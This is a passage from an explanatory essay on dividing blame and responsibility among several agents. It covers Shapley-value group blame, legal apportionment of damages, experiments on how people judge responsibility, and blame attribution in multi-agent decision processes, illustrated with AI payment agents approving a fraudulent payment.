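In their version, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that ten others will, so they all overfish and the fish die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives each fisherman almost no blame, because his choice matters only if exactly nine others overfish. Even if he thinks that each of the other 99 has only a one-in-five chance of overfishing, the probability of exactly nine is about 0.0017. We also can't easily call his beliefs unreasonable, because his prediction was correct.

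Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group. They ask how much a joint effort, such as lobbying for a legal limit on catches or installing sensors to monitor them, would have lowered the probability of the harm. Let δ be that reduction, and let C be the extra cost to the group, or 0 if the effort would have saved money. As in the individual definition, the number N sets how much cost matters.

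group blame = δ × (N − C) / N

If several joint efforts were possible, the group's blame is the highest figure that any of them gives. Suppose the fish were certain to die, sensors would have cut the probability to 0.1, and N is 100. If organising this would have cost 20, the group's blame is 0.9 × 80/100 = 0.72. If no two fishermen speak the same language and the cost would have been 95, the blame is only 0.9 × 5/100 = 0.045. Blame depends on whether the fishermen could have cooperated and at what cost, not on whether they would have wanted to.

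We can calculate group blame for every coalition of fishermen, and these figures define a cooperative game. A larger coalition never has less blame than a smaller one inside it, because the larger one can always leave the work to the smaller one. The Shapley value divides the full group's blame among its members.

This fixes the total, but each fisherman's share is still tiny. If all 100 are alike, a group blame of 0.72 gives each of them 0.0072. Even if coordination had been free and certain to work, each would get only 0.01, and with 1,000 fishermen it would be 0.001. Efficiency guarantees this. Dividing the blame this way answers the objection that the group's blame had vanished, but it doesn't accommodate the view that each fisherman did something seriously wrong.

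### A committee of seven

In Friedenberg and Halpern's main example, the shares are unequal. Seven committee members vote on a bill that needs four votes to pass. All seven think it should pass, but members 1 to 5 vote against it, and it fails. A member might vote this way to please constituents while hoping that the others will pass the bill.

Member 1 believed that each of the other six would vote yes with probability 0.6. She also believed that any n members could pressure their colleagues, at a cost of 100 each, and raise every colleague's probability of voting yes by 0.05n. If she was one of the n, she could also have switched her own vote at a further cost of 2,000. Each of the other members' situations differs from hers in one respect.

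| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blame | Member's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Switching her own vote would cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure adds only 0.03n | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs 150 per person | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | Each colleague starts at 0.4 | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Most of these figures make sense. Member 2 is more to blame than member 1 because she could have changed her vote more easily. The group's blame stays the same because the best plan for all seven is to apply pressure without asking member 2 to switch. Member 6 gets a little blame even though she voted for the bill, because she could have pressed her colleagues to vote for it too.

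Surprisingly, Member 3's belief that pressure would be less effective lowers the group's blame from 0.390 to 0.317 but raises hers from 0.073 to 0.079. Recalculating the example with N = 5,000, which reproduces the published figures, shows why. Each entry below is the member's marginal contribution when she joins a group of the given size.

| Others already in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
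|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.196 | 0.115 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.073 |
| Member 3 | 0.183 | 0.135 | 0.086 | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.079 |

If pressure works well, six colleagues can almost guarantee the bill and a seventh adds little, but the seventh is still useful if pressure works badly. Member 3 would achieve less alone than member 1, but her help adds more in most of the larger groups.

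Members 1 and 5 voted the same way and had the same options. They differ only in what they expected of the others, yet member 5's blame is 0.125 and member 1's is 0.073. Member 5 thought the bill was in more trouble, so she had more room to improve its chances. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the effect reverses if a member thinks her colleagues are nearly hopeless, because pressuring them would then achieve little.

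The figures in the last column also don't add up to any group's blame, since each is based on different beliefs and costs. Efficiency holds only if everyone's share is calculated from the same beliefs, either one person's or those that society thinks a reasonable person would hold. Friedenberg and Halpern leave the choice of beliefs to whoever uses the definition.

### When one wrong follows another

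Courts often have to divide damages among people who acted one after another, each making the victim's injury worse. Ferey and Dehez treat such cases as games in which each later injury depends on all the earlier wrongs. Without the first wrong there would have been no injury, and without the second there would have been only the first injury.

Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the damage that three successive wrongdoers add. The Shapley value splits each amount equally among the person who added it and everyone who came before:

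- The first pays d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3.
- The second pays d₂/2 + d₃/3.
- The third pays d₃/3.

If three wrongdoers each add $30,000 of damage in turn, they pay $55,000, $25,000 and $10,000 respectively. Nobody pays for damage done before their own act. Another rule is to charge each wrongdoer for all the damage that would not have happened without them, then reduce every charge by the same amount until the charges add up to the total damage. Under that rule, the third wrongdoer pays nothing in this example. If the second had added $60,000 instead, the third would receive $10,000.

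Ferey and Dehez argue that courts already reason this way, and their main example is an English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak after childhood polio, fell on the forecourt of the bank where she worked. Her doctors later negligently advised her to have the leg amputated above the knee. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the first sum and 25 per cent of the second, and the trust for the other 75 per cent. The bank therefore bore about £81,947 and the trust £84,006.

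With equal weights, the Shapley value would have assigned £109,949 to the bank and £56,004 to the trust. The court's division is a weighted Shapley value with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. But this is weak evidence that judges follow the theory, because any percentages the court chose for the amputation would have produced a weighted Shapley value. In these sequential cases, every division is a weighted Shapley value if no group pays less than the harm it would have caused alone or more than the harm it added.

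The theory is more useful for showing what judges still have to decide after they have established who caused what. In its 2000 rules on apportionment, the American Law Institute recommends the same two steps, dividing the damage by causation where possible and then dividing each remaining part by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez concede that shares that add up to the damage do not always give people the best incentives to prevent it.

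### Equal shares for opposite cases

The two limits on what a group should pay cannot both hold for the merging fires. Either fire alone would have done all the damage D, so each person who started one should pay at least D, but the total damage is only D. The Shapley value still assigns each person D/2. It would assign the same shares if neither fire could have burned the house without the other.

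Suppose a harm has five contributors. If any one act would have been enough for the harm, the charge falls on whoever joins first, and each share is 1/5. If the harm needed all five acts, the charge falls on whoever joins last, and each share is again 1/5. The shares are the same even though no one could have prevented the harm alone in the first case and anyone could have in the second. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

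The same coincidence can occur when contributions are unequal. In one of Ferey and Dehez's examples, three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of poison into a salmon pond, where 75 units are enough to kill the fish. The fish would have survived without the first firm's poison, which was not enough by itself. Its share is 2/3, and the others' shares are 1/6 each. In another example, three people leave weights of 6, 3 and 3 on a railway bridge that collapses under a train if the extra weight reaches 6. The heaviest weight was enough by itself but was not needed. The shares are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

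The Shapley value gives the same shares whether any one act is enough to cause the harm or every act is needed. We can measure a coalition by the harm its members would have caused if everyone else had behaved properly, or by the harm they would have prevented by behaving properly themselves while everyone else acted as they did. Switching between the two cases only swaps these measures, and both measures give the same Shapley values.

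This is reasonable for dividing a bill, because five people who did the same thing should probably pay the same amount in either case, but it is a poor guide to action. Philosophy Now describes a case in which a hundred people will die unless four rescuers all join a mission, and one of the four could instead save fifty others alone. That rescuer's equal share of the hundred lives is 25, which is fewer than fifty, but if the rescuer leaves to save the fifty, all hundred will die. An engineer deciding whether to fix one of the five agents likewise needs to know whether the fix would have stopped the payment, and she can't learn that from a share of 1/5.

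### What everyone else is assumed to do

To calculate v(S), we need a baseline, which is what we assume each agent does outside the coalition. So far, we have assumed that every agent outside the coalition rejects the payment. But some agents might have approved it even if their developers had configured them properly, perhaps because they had no access to the data that would have exposed the fraud. If the baseline is what each agent would do when properly configured, those agents approve whether or not they are in the coalition, so their share is zero. The other agents' shares then change too. Suppose the vote was 5–0.

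| Agents that would have approved even if properly configured | Share of each of the other agents |
|---|---|
| None | 1/5 ($18,000) |
| One | 1/4 ($22,500) |
| Two | 1/3 ($30,000) |
| Three | 0 |

In the last row, the payment would have gone out even if every developer had done their job, so there is no loss from bad configuration to divide. Agent 2's developer could therefore owe $18,000, $30,000 or nothing for the same mistake, depending on how good the other agents could have been.

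Agents that respond to one another make the choice harder. Suppose again that agents 1, 2 and 3 approve, agent 5 rejects, and agent 4 is a backup that approves only if agent 3 rejects. There are at least three defensible ways to set up the game:

- If we hold agent 4 at its actual rejection, agents 1, 2 and 3 each owe $30,000.
- If we let agent 4 respond as designed but treat it as part of the system and not as a contributor, agents 1 and 2 can release the payment without agent 3. They owe $45,000 each and agent 3 owes nothing.
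- If we count agent 4's readiness to approve as its own contribution, agents 1 and 2 owe $37,500 each, and agents 3 and 4 owe $7,500 each. Agent 4 then owes money although it rejected the fraudulent payment.

The shares add up to $90,000 every time, and Young's axioms hold in each game. The axioms apply only once we have a value for every coalition, so we cannot use them to decide which game is the right one.

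The rule for successive injuries assumes that no later injury would have happened without the earlier ones. Ferey and Dehez point out that this is not true of asbestos exposure. If one employer had not exposed a worker to asbestos, later employers could still have done so and added to the risk of disease. Courts would then need an estimate, perhaps from epidemiology, of the risk from every combination of exposures.

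### Blame that belongs to no one

A more basic objection is that a group's blame sometimes cannot be divided at all. Cooper (1968), in *Collective Responsibility*, notes that some descriptions of a collection apply to each of its members, as when an old stamp collection consists of old stamps. Others apply only to the whole, as when a stew is delicious although none of its ingredients is delicious alone. Cooper thinks a group can likewise be to blame although none of its members is to blame individually.

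Cooper's example is a tennis club that has to close. The committee tried hard, the members paid their subscriptions promptly, and everyone attended the social events until it was clear that these were always miserable, but the club lacked team spirit. Cooper holds that we can blame the club for falling below the standard we expect of clubs without thinking that any member fell below the standard we expect of a person.

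Friedenberg and Halpern say that Cooper would reject the efficiency axiom in such cases, and this seems right. They also read the stew as an example in which no ingredient has a specific degree of effect on the flavour. But Cooper says only that no ingredient need be delicious by itself, and accepts that the flavour results from the ingredients' qualities. One could therefore work out how much each club member contributed to the bad atmosphere and still agree with Cooper, as long as one didn't call those contributions shares of blame.

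Downie (1969), in a reply to Cooper also called *Collective Responsibility*, accepts that a group can be responsible in a way we cannot analyse in terms of its members, but denies that this is *moral* responsibility. Cooper, however, did mean blame in the full sense. *Collective Responsibility—Again* (1969) endorses the view that responsibility makes blame or praise fitting, and rejects only the idea that responsibility depends on whether blaming people works.

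The dispute depends largely on whether someone can be to blame for what they could not have avoided. Cooper thinks they can, and gives the example of a driver too unskilled to avoid a crash that most drivers would have avoided. If Cooper is right, a club can be to blame for a failure that none of its members could have prevented. Those who think, as Porter and colleagues do, that blame requires a real chance to act otherwise have good reason to side with Downie about the club. On their view, there is no moral blame to divide for the club's closure.

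Damages are easier to divide than blame. If the club owed $4,000 in rent when it closed, its 40 members could pay $100 each without anyone deciding that each was one-fortieth to blame.

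## How do people judge responsibility among several agents?

The formal methods can give different figures for the same act. After a 5–0 vote for the fraudulent payment, each approval has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 and a Shapley value of 1/5. Psychologists have compared these methods' predictions with the ratings people give when several contributors produce a result together. They often use team games because the rules define exactly how the members' results combine, so participants don't have to guess what would have happened otherwise.

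### Counting triangles

*Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010) reports the first test of Chockler and Halpern's score, 1/(k+1). Sixty-nine participants each played ten rounds of a game in a team with three computer players. In each round, participants had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. They then saw how far off every player's answer was and rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10.

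The rule for winning was different for each of three groups of participants. In the first group, the team won if the four errors added up to no more than 6. In the second, it won if nobody was off by more than 2. In the third, it won if at least one player got the exact number.

Suppose a team wins only if every player is off by at most 2, and it loses because one player is off by 4 and another by 3. The table shows what three simple theories predict for each player.

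| Player's error | Responsibility matches the error | But-for test | 1/(k+1), multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score predicted the ratings best. Its median correlation with individual participants' ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching the error. It was the best predictor for 52 of the 69 participants, and matching the error was best for the other 17.

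Still, a correlation of 0.61 leaves more than half of the variation in a typical person's ratings unexplained. One reason is that people cared how badly a player had done. They blamed a player more for an error of 4 than for an error of 3, although both exceeded the limit of 2 and the score counts both equally as failures.

Three of the four players were computers, but Gerstenberg and Lagnado report no comparison between blame for people and blame for machines.

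### Does it matter who else failed?

A simpler theory could explain much of this result. Under this theory, people divide a fixed amount of blame equally among everyone who failed, without thinking about what would have happened otherwise. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, designed games in which that theory and the score predict different judgments.

In the first experiment, 83 students in Jerusalem read about four chefs competing as a team in a television contest. Chefs A and B each cook a starter, C cooks the main dish, and D cooks the dessert. The team wins if the main dish, the dessert and at least one starter succeed. B is A's *substitute* because the team needs only one good starter. C and D are A's *complements* because a good starter helps the team only if their dishes also succeed. In the second experiment, 61 students in London judged a computer game with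 the same structure.

The table shows how much participants blamed A when A failed and the team lost.

| Who succeeded | 1/(k+1) for A | Equal division | Blame, first experiment (7-point scale) | Blame, second experiment (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | 1/2 | Not tested | 6.95 |

In both experiments, people blamed A clearly less when B succeeded than when C did. If they had divided blame equally, it would have made no difference which of the two succeeded. The result fits the score, since a second good starter would have added nothing.

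The score also predicts that A's blame will rise when C succeeds, because A is then closer to making the difference. A's blame did not rise significantly in either experiment, or in a third with 40 participants in the United States. It rose only when C and D both succeeded, which meant A could have won the game for the team.

The score also fails to explain why participants blamed C and D more than A and B when all four players failed. Each player was two changes away from being decisive, so each scored 1/3. Zultan and colleagues suggest that people are sensitive to the number of ways a player could become decisive. A could become decisive only if C and D both succeeded, while D could do so in two ways, because C had to succeed along with either A or B.

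They therefore extended the formula. If there are several ways to make a player decisive, requiring n₁, n₂ and so on changes, then k becomes

k = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)

and the score is still 1/(k+1). For D, two ways of two changes each give k = 1 and a score of 1/2, while A's score stays at 1/3. The third experiment tested this on a game in which D must succeed, along with either C or both A and B. All four players failed.

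| Player | Original score | Extended score | Mean blame out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 13.00 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 13.35 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 15.35 |
| D | 1/2 | 3/5 | 19.25 |

The extended score correctly puts D above C, but it gives strange results for votes, where there are many ways to make a voter decisive. After an 11–0 election, there are 252 ways to choose the five other voters who must switch, so k is 5/252 and each voter scores 0.98. This is almost the same as the score of 1 after a 6–5 election, although the original formula was meant to separate those two cases. For the payment, the extended score is 3/4 after both a 5–0 and a 4–1 vote. Zultan and colleagues identified something that people notice, but their formula doesn't work well for large groups.

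### How important a member looked beforehand

Suppose someone attacks a stranger in front of several bystanders, any one of whom could stop it. If nobody helps, each bystander has a degree of responsibility of 1, no matter how many there are. Yet people feel less responsible when others could also have helped.

To explain this, *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) distinguishes two things that could affect a judgment. *Pivotality* is how close a person came to making the difference, which the 1/(k+1) score measures after the event. *Criticality* is how important the person's contribution looked before anyone acted. A lone bystander is more critical than one of ten, even though all of them turn out to be pivotal.

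Forty people recruited online first rated how critical player A was in various team games, then saw the results and rated A's responsibility. A simple rule predicted the criticality ratings with a correlation of 0.97. It gives a player 1 if the team cannot win without that player, and divides 1 equally among players who can substitute for one another. The probability that A would be decisive was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.62.

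The next table shows how well each theory predicted the responsibility ratings.

| Theory | Correlation with responsibility ratings |
|---|---|
| Criticality rule alone | 0.67 |
| But-for test alone | 0.74 |
| 1/(k+1) alone | 0.77 |
| Criticality rule and but-for test | 0.89 |
| Criticality rule and 1/(k+1) | 0.90 |

Adding criticality clearly improves the predictions, but 1/(k+1) does only slightly better overall than the plain but-for test, because the two made nearly the same predictions for most of these games. Better evidence for the score comes from four cases in which A was equally critical. A's average rating was 48 out of 100 when two changes would have made A decisive, 58 when one would have, and 82 and 90 in the two cases where A was already decisive. The but-for test cannot explain why the average was 48 rather than 0 when two changes were needed.

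Criticality also affected ratings when pivotality stayed the same. Among players one change away from being decisive, the average rating was 25 for a less critical player and 66 for a more critical one.

Criticality sometimes even reversed the order that the score predicts. Suppose player A and three teammates all fail. Each scores 1 if one success would have been enough, and 1/4 if the team needed all four to succeed. Participants nevertheless held A more responsible when all four had to succeed.

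The payment agents could face the same two situations. Under one rule, a single rejection stops a payment, so after five approvals any agent could have prevented the loss alone. Under another rule, a single approval releases it, so no agent could have prevented the loss alone. If people judged the agents as they judged the players, they would blame each agent more under the second rule.

In *Making a positive difference*, Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023) studied what makes a player seem critical by varying the structure of the task and the players' abilities. The best model treated criticality as the credit a player could expect if the team succeeded, and ignored the ways the team might fail. This helps explain why the probability of being decisive predicts people's judgments so badly. If B succeeds half the time, A has a 50 per cent chance of being decisive whether the team needs one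 success or two, but people see A as more critical when the team needs two.

### Ratings that add up to more than the whole

The Shapley value always divides a fixed total, but people generally do this only when judging pairs. *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship* (Nordbye and Teigen, 2014) reports that, in experiments Teigen and Brun published in 2011, ratings for two people tended to add up to 100 per cent. With more than two people to rate, participants did not divide a fixed total unless the experimenter gave them a set number of points to distribute.

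In the last game that Zultan and colleagues tested, the blame ratings for the four players added up to about 61, with each player rated on a scale that ended at 20. The ratings were not percentages, so they did not have to add up to a fixed total. Participants seem to have judged how much each player was to blame, and blaming one player heavily did not stop them from blaming another.

Asking people to assign blame in percentages can change what they report. A jury told to divide liability into shares that add up to 100 per cent will do so, but this isn't evidence that the jurors think of blame as a fixed quantity.

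### When someone else breaks a rule

In *Carter v. Towne*, an American case from 1870, a seller supplied gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child was injured. The court decided that the seller was not the cause of the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent.

Earlier experiments had shown that people see someone who breaks a rule as more of a cause. In *Causal Superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues tested whether this also makes other people seem less of a cause. In their first experiment, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends. Her husband Bill already has the right half, which he either bought from a friend or stole. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that each person caused the couple to own the pair. When Bill had stolen his half instead of buying it, his rating rose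 from 4.80 to 5.97 and Sue's fell from 4.40 to 3.37, although she did the same thing in both versions.

Two more experiments involved colleagues called Billy and Suzy. In one, a computer deleted emails when both logged in at once. In the other, they set off a motion detector by arriving at the office. Suzy always followed the rules, and Billy sometimes broke them.

| Case | Innocent person's rating if the other obeyed the rules | If the other broke them | Drop in standard deviations |
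|---|---|---|---|
| Bookends (60 participants) | 4.40 | 3.37 | 0.57 |
| Computer (120 participants) | 4.12 | 2.13 | 1.02 |
| Detector that needs two people | 4.11 | 2.46 | 0.90 |
| Detector that needs one person | 4.62 | 4.53 | 0.05 |

The detector experiment, with 240 participants, is the most informative. Suzy's rating fell when Billy broke a rule, but only if the detector needed two people. Kominsky and colleagues argue that people readily imagine Billy keeping the rule and staying away. Suzy's arrival would then not have set off a detector that needs two people, so her act seems to have been enough only because of his misconduct. If the detector needs just one person, she would have set it off anyway.

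On a rival theory, people judge blame first and then adjust their view of the causes to fit. Participants would then lower Suzy's rating because they want to excuse her. But in one version of the computer story, the deleted emails contained viruses, so the outcome was good and there was nothing to excuse. Suzy's rating still fell, from 4.27 to 2.90. The wish to excuse her may also contribute, because the average fall over good and bad outcomes was larger, at about two points, though the difference between the two outcomes narrowly missed statistical significance.

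In a fourth experiment, an unlikely roll of two dice replaced the wrongful act. People's judgments changed in a similar way, so the effect does not depend on anyone behaving immorally.

### Intentions and roles

People also take intentions into account, and group membership affects how they do so. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) gave 1,002 Americans stories in which someone acted alone or with others. In one story, Stacey notices that a climbing harness may be unsafe, straps Kate into it and asks her to go first. Kate falls and dies. In another version, Stacey does this with Anita and James. Participants rated how much punishment Stacey deserved.

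Across the stories, people recommended more punishment for deliberate killings than for accidental ones or failed attempts. They also recommended more punishment for someone who killed alone than for someone who killed as part of a group. The odds of a harsher rating were about 1.8 times as high for acting alone as for acting in a group when the killing was deliberate, and about 1.5 times as high when it was accidental. For failed attempts, acting in a group made no significant difference.

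Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people think each member of a group causes less of the harm, not that each has a weaker intention. A follow-up supports this, since the reduction was much smaller for offences without a victim, such as desecrating a grave. But the formula for degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), does not obviously explain the reduction. If Anita and James could each have saved Kate by speaking up, as Stacey could, then all three have a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as a killer who acts alone.

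People's judgments of responsibility also depend on each agent's role. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) compares people who decide on an action with people who carry it out. Participants blamed deciders for bad results but did not praise them for good ones, an asymmetry that is a known sign of moral judgment. The asymmetry did not appear for the people who carried out the decision. A score that depends only on how acts combine cannot reflect this difference between roles, because an order and its execution may both be necessary for the harm.

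### Simulating what would have happened

These experiments show how ratings vary, but say less about how people arrive at them. The leading account is the *counterfactual simulation model*, which Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues developed for collisions between balls. Suppose ball A knocks ball B through a gate. According to the model, a person judges whether A caused this as follows:

1. Imagine the same scene without ball A.
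2. Work out where B would have gone, allowing for some uncertainty about its path.
3. Repeat this several times.
4. Judge A to be a cause to the extent that B misses the gate in these imagined runs.

If B was heading well wide of the gate, it misses in nearly every run, and A clearly seems to be the cause. If B was heading for the edge of the gate, it misses in some runs and not in others, and the judgment falls in the middle.

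To apply the same method to the payment, we make agent 1 reject and give each of the other four agents a 10 per cent chance of voting differently than it did.

| Actual vote | 1/(k+1) | Simulated runs in which the payment stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.33 | 5% |
| 4–1 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 3–2 | 1.00 | 84% |

Both measures fall as the number of spare approvals grows. Unlike the score, the simulation can also weight each change by its likelihood. For example, if agents 2 and 3 were more likely to switch, the simulation would give agent 1 a higher figure after a 5–0 vote.

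But 5 per cent looks too low as a prediction of people's judgments. Lagnado and colleagues found an average rating of 48 out of 100 for a player who was also two changes away from being decisive. Later versions of the simulation model add further tests, such as whether the act would have been enough by itself and whether it affected how the outcome came about. These additions let the model cover overdetermination, but they also give it more ways to fit any set of ratings.

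Related models simulate people instead of balls. One replaces the person with someone else, and predicts more responsibility for people who would have been hard to replace. Another also accounts for what the act reveals about the person's character. Kominsky and colleagues' explanation is compatible with simulation, since it concerns which alternatives people choose to imagine. The explanations that people divide blame equally or want to excuse the innocent compete more directly with simulation, but each has trouble explaining at least one experiment described above.

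None of this proves that people run simulations in their heads. Gerstenberg and Lagnado say it is unclear whether their participants reasoned explicitly about alternatives, and Zultan and colleagues do not claim that people literally count paths.

### Should the formal measures follow people's judgments?

Chockler says the Halpern–Pearl approach is useful in computer science partly because it matches intuition well, and that the score captures people's judgments "at a qualitative level". In the experiments, people usually do hold someone less responsible when more changes would have been needed to make that person decisive, but they also respond to much that the score leaves out.

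Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. A score meant to predict how jurors or customers will react to a failure should come from the model that best fits their ratings, which means adding at least criticality. An engineer looking for faults to fix has no reason to match those ratings. Lowering an agent's score because people blame substitutes less could hide from the engineer that fixing that agent alone would have stopped the payment.

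For blame, we need to separate departures that reveal a real gap in the score from those that look like mistakes. Player D was part of every way the team could win, so participants were right to see a difference between D and C. Nordbye and Teigen found what looks like a mistake when they asked Norwegians about possible results of the chess match between Magnus Carlsen, their compatriot, and Viswanathan Anand. In one sample of 30 students, Carlsen got an average responsibility rating of 5.9 out of 10 and Anand 4.6, whoever won. This preference for Carlsen changed when the questions described the same results as Anand's wins and losses, although a measure of responsibility should not depend on whose name comes first.

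The bystander case is a stronger reason to let a formal measure correct people's judgments. If an institution blamed each person less whenever others could also have helped, everyone would have less reason to help when one person's help is enough. Giving each bystander a responsibility score of 1 avoids this problem.

The effect of broken rules is harder to classify. If "cause" refers to what physically happened, Suzy's part in setting off the detector cannot depend on whether Billy had permission to be there. If it refers to how reliably her act would have led to the result, his misconduct may be relevant, because she could normally have expected him to stay away. A single rating of how far Suzy "caused" the alarm may mix these two judgments, so an investigator who needs both should ask for them separately.

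## What happens to blame when agents act in sequence and respond to it?

The five payment agents vote only once, but in many teams the agents act in sequence and react to each other. One agent plans a step, another carries it out and a third checks the result. An early act may then affect the outcome mainly by changing what other agents do later, which makes its contribution harder to isolate. Agents that act repeatedly can also learn from the blame they receive, as can the developers who train them. A method that divides blame sensibly after a single vote may encourage bad conduct once agents adjust to it.

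### Blame as a gap in performance

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use a standard model of repeated joint decisions, the multi-agent Markov decision process. At each step, every agent observes the current state of the world and chooses an action. The state and the actions together determine that step's reward and the probability of each possible next state. An agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The team's performance is the total reward its policies earn on average, with later rewards counting slightly less.

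The blame to be divided is the gap between the best performance the team could have achieved and its actual performance. For a coalition S, let Δ(S) be the improvement if its members switched to the best policies available to them while everyone else carried on as before. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare several ways to turn these figures into blame:

- *Marginal contribution* charges each agent for the improvement it could have made by changing alone.
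- The Shapley value uses Δ(S) as the value of each coalition.
- The *Banzhaf index* averages what an agent adds over all coalitions of the other agents, giving each coalition the same weight.
- *Average participation*, their own proposal, splits Δ(S) equally among the members of S, leaving out any agent that never adds anything to any coalition. It then averages the results over all non-empty coalitions.

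We can treat the $90,000 payment as a game with one step. After a 5–0 vote, any three agents could have stopped the payment by rejecting it. Agent 1 makes a difference only when it joins a coalition of exactly two others, and 6 of the 16 possible coalitions of the other four agents have that size. Its Banzhaf index is therefore 6/16 of $90,000, or $33,750. Of the 31 non-empty coalitions, 16 have at least three members, so average participation distributes 16/31 of $90,000 among the five agents.

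| Charge for each approval | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | $0 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Shapley value | $18,000 | $22,500 | $30,000 |
| Banzhaf index | $33,750 | $33,750 | $22,500 |
| Average participation | $9,290 | $15,970 | $27,100 |

Only the Shapley values always add up to $90,000. The Banzhaf index distributes $168,750 after a 5–0 vote and $67,500 after a 3–2 vote. Average participation never distributes more than the gap and often distributes much less.

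Another method assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more harm than that group could have prevented. After a 5–0 vote, it assigns no blame, because no agent could have stopped the payment alone. After a 3–2 vote, it assigns the full $90,000 to the three approving agents but doesn't determine how to divide it among them.

### More blame for acting better

If an agent changes its policy so that the team does better, and nobody else changes theirs, the agent's blame should not go up. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this *performance monotonicity*, and it seems a modest requirement for any score meant to encourage good work.

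They prove that no method can satisfy it together with efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for agents that add nothing to any coalition. The proof needs only two agents, each of which acts once and chooses 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the team's reward.

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
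| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both agents choose 0. The team earns 0 when it could have earned 2, and either agent could have closed the whole gap by choosing 2. By symmetry they get equal blame, and by efficiency the blame adds up to 2, so each gets 1.

If agent 1 chooses 1 instead, while agent 2 still chooses 0, the team earns 0.9, which leaves a gap of 1.1. The reward is now 0.9 whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2's blame must be 0, and agent 1 gets all 1.1. Agent 1 has improved the team's result from 0 to 0.9, but its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1.

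Young's axiom of strong monotonicity doesn't prevent this, because it concerns an agent's marginal contributions, not its conduct. Agent 1 added nothing to a coalition with agent 2 when agent 2 could close the gap by itself, but it adds 1.1 once agent 2 is powerless.

The higher figure correctly shows who could still remove the shortfall, but it would create a perverse incentive. If agent 1's developer had to pay in proportion to the agent's blame, the developer would save money by leaving the agent on its worse policy.

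It would be hard to justify giving up symmetry or blaming an agent that could have changed nothing, so in practice the choice is between efficiency and performance monotonicity. Efficiency matters more when a victim needs full compensation, and performance monotonicity matters more when the aim is to improve future conduct.

Marginal contribution satisfies performance monotonicity but not efficiency. In the example, it lowers agent 1's blame from 2 to 1.1. Average participation is a compromise, since it guarantees performance monotonicity only if the same agents can make a difference before and after the change. In the example, agent 2 can no longer make a difference, so the guarantee doesn't apply, but agent 1's blame still falls from 1 to 0.73. If we replace every 0.9 in the table with 0.3, however, agent 1's blame under average participation rises from 1 to 1.13, even though the team still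 does better than before.

### Two simulated teams

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested for this problem in a grid world where two agents steer one figure across an 8 × 8 board. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and entering a dangerous cell brings a penalty of 0.5. Agent 1 chooses the moves but sometimes ignores the extra penalty for dangerous cells. Agent 2 can override a move for a penalty of 0.05, and it plans its overrides using an estimate of how often agent 1 follows the best policy.

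Agent 2 serves the team best when its estimate of its partner is correct, so it should receive the least blame in that case. Marginal contribution and average participation gave this result, but under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, agent 2 could have reduced its blame by acting on a false estimate.

The second simulation tested the methods on a task that requires agents to coordinate. Four agents, whose choices carry weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower level. At each step, the team gains a point if the combined weight on the lower level reaches a threshold, and otherwise loses one. The threshold is 1, 7, 9 or 10, depending on the version. All four agents always choose the upper level. The table gives the total blame as a share of the performance gap, calculated from these weights and thresholds.

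| Fewest agents that must change | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 125% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 75% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 7% |

Marginal contribution has the best incentive property, but it assigns no blame when the team can improve only if several agents change together. A team could therefore stay on its worst policy without any agent being blamed. Average participation does assign some blame in these cases, but very little when all four agents have to change.

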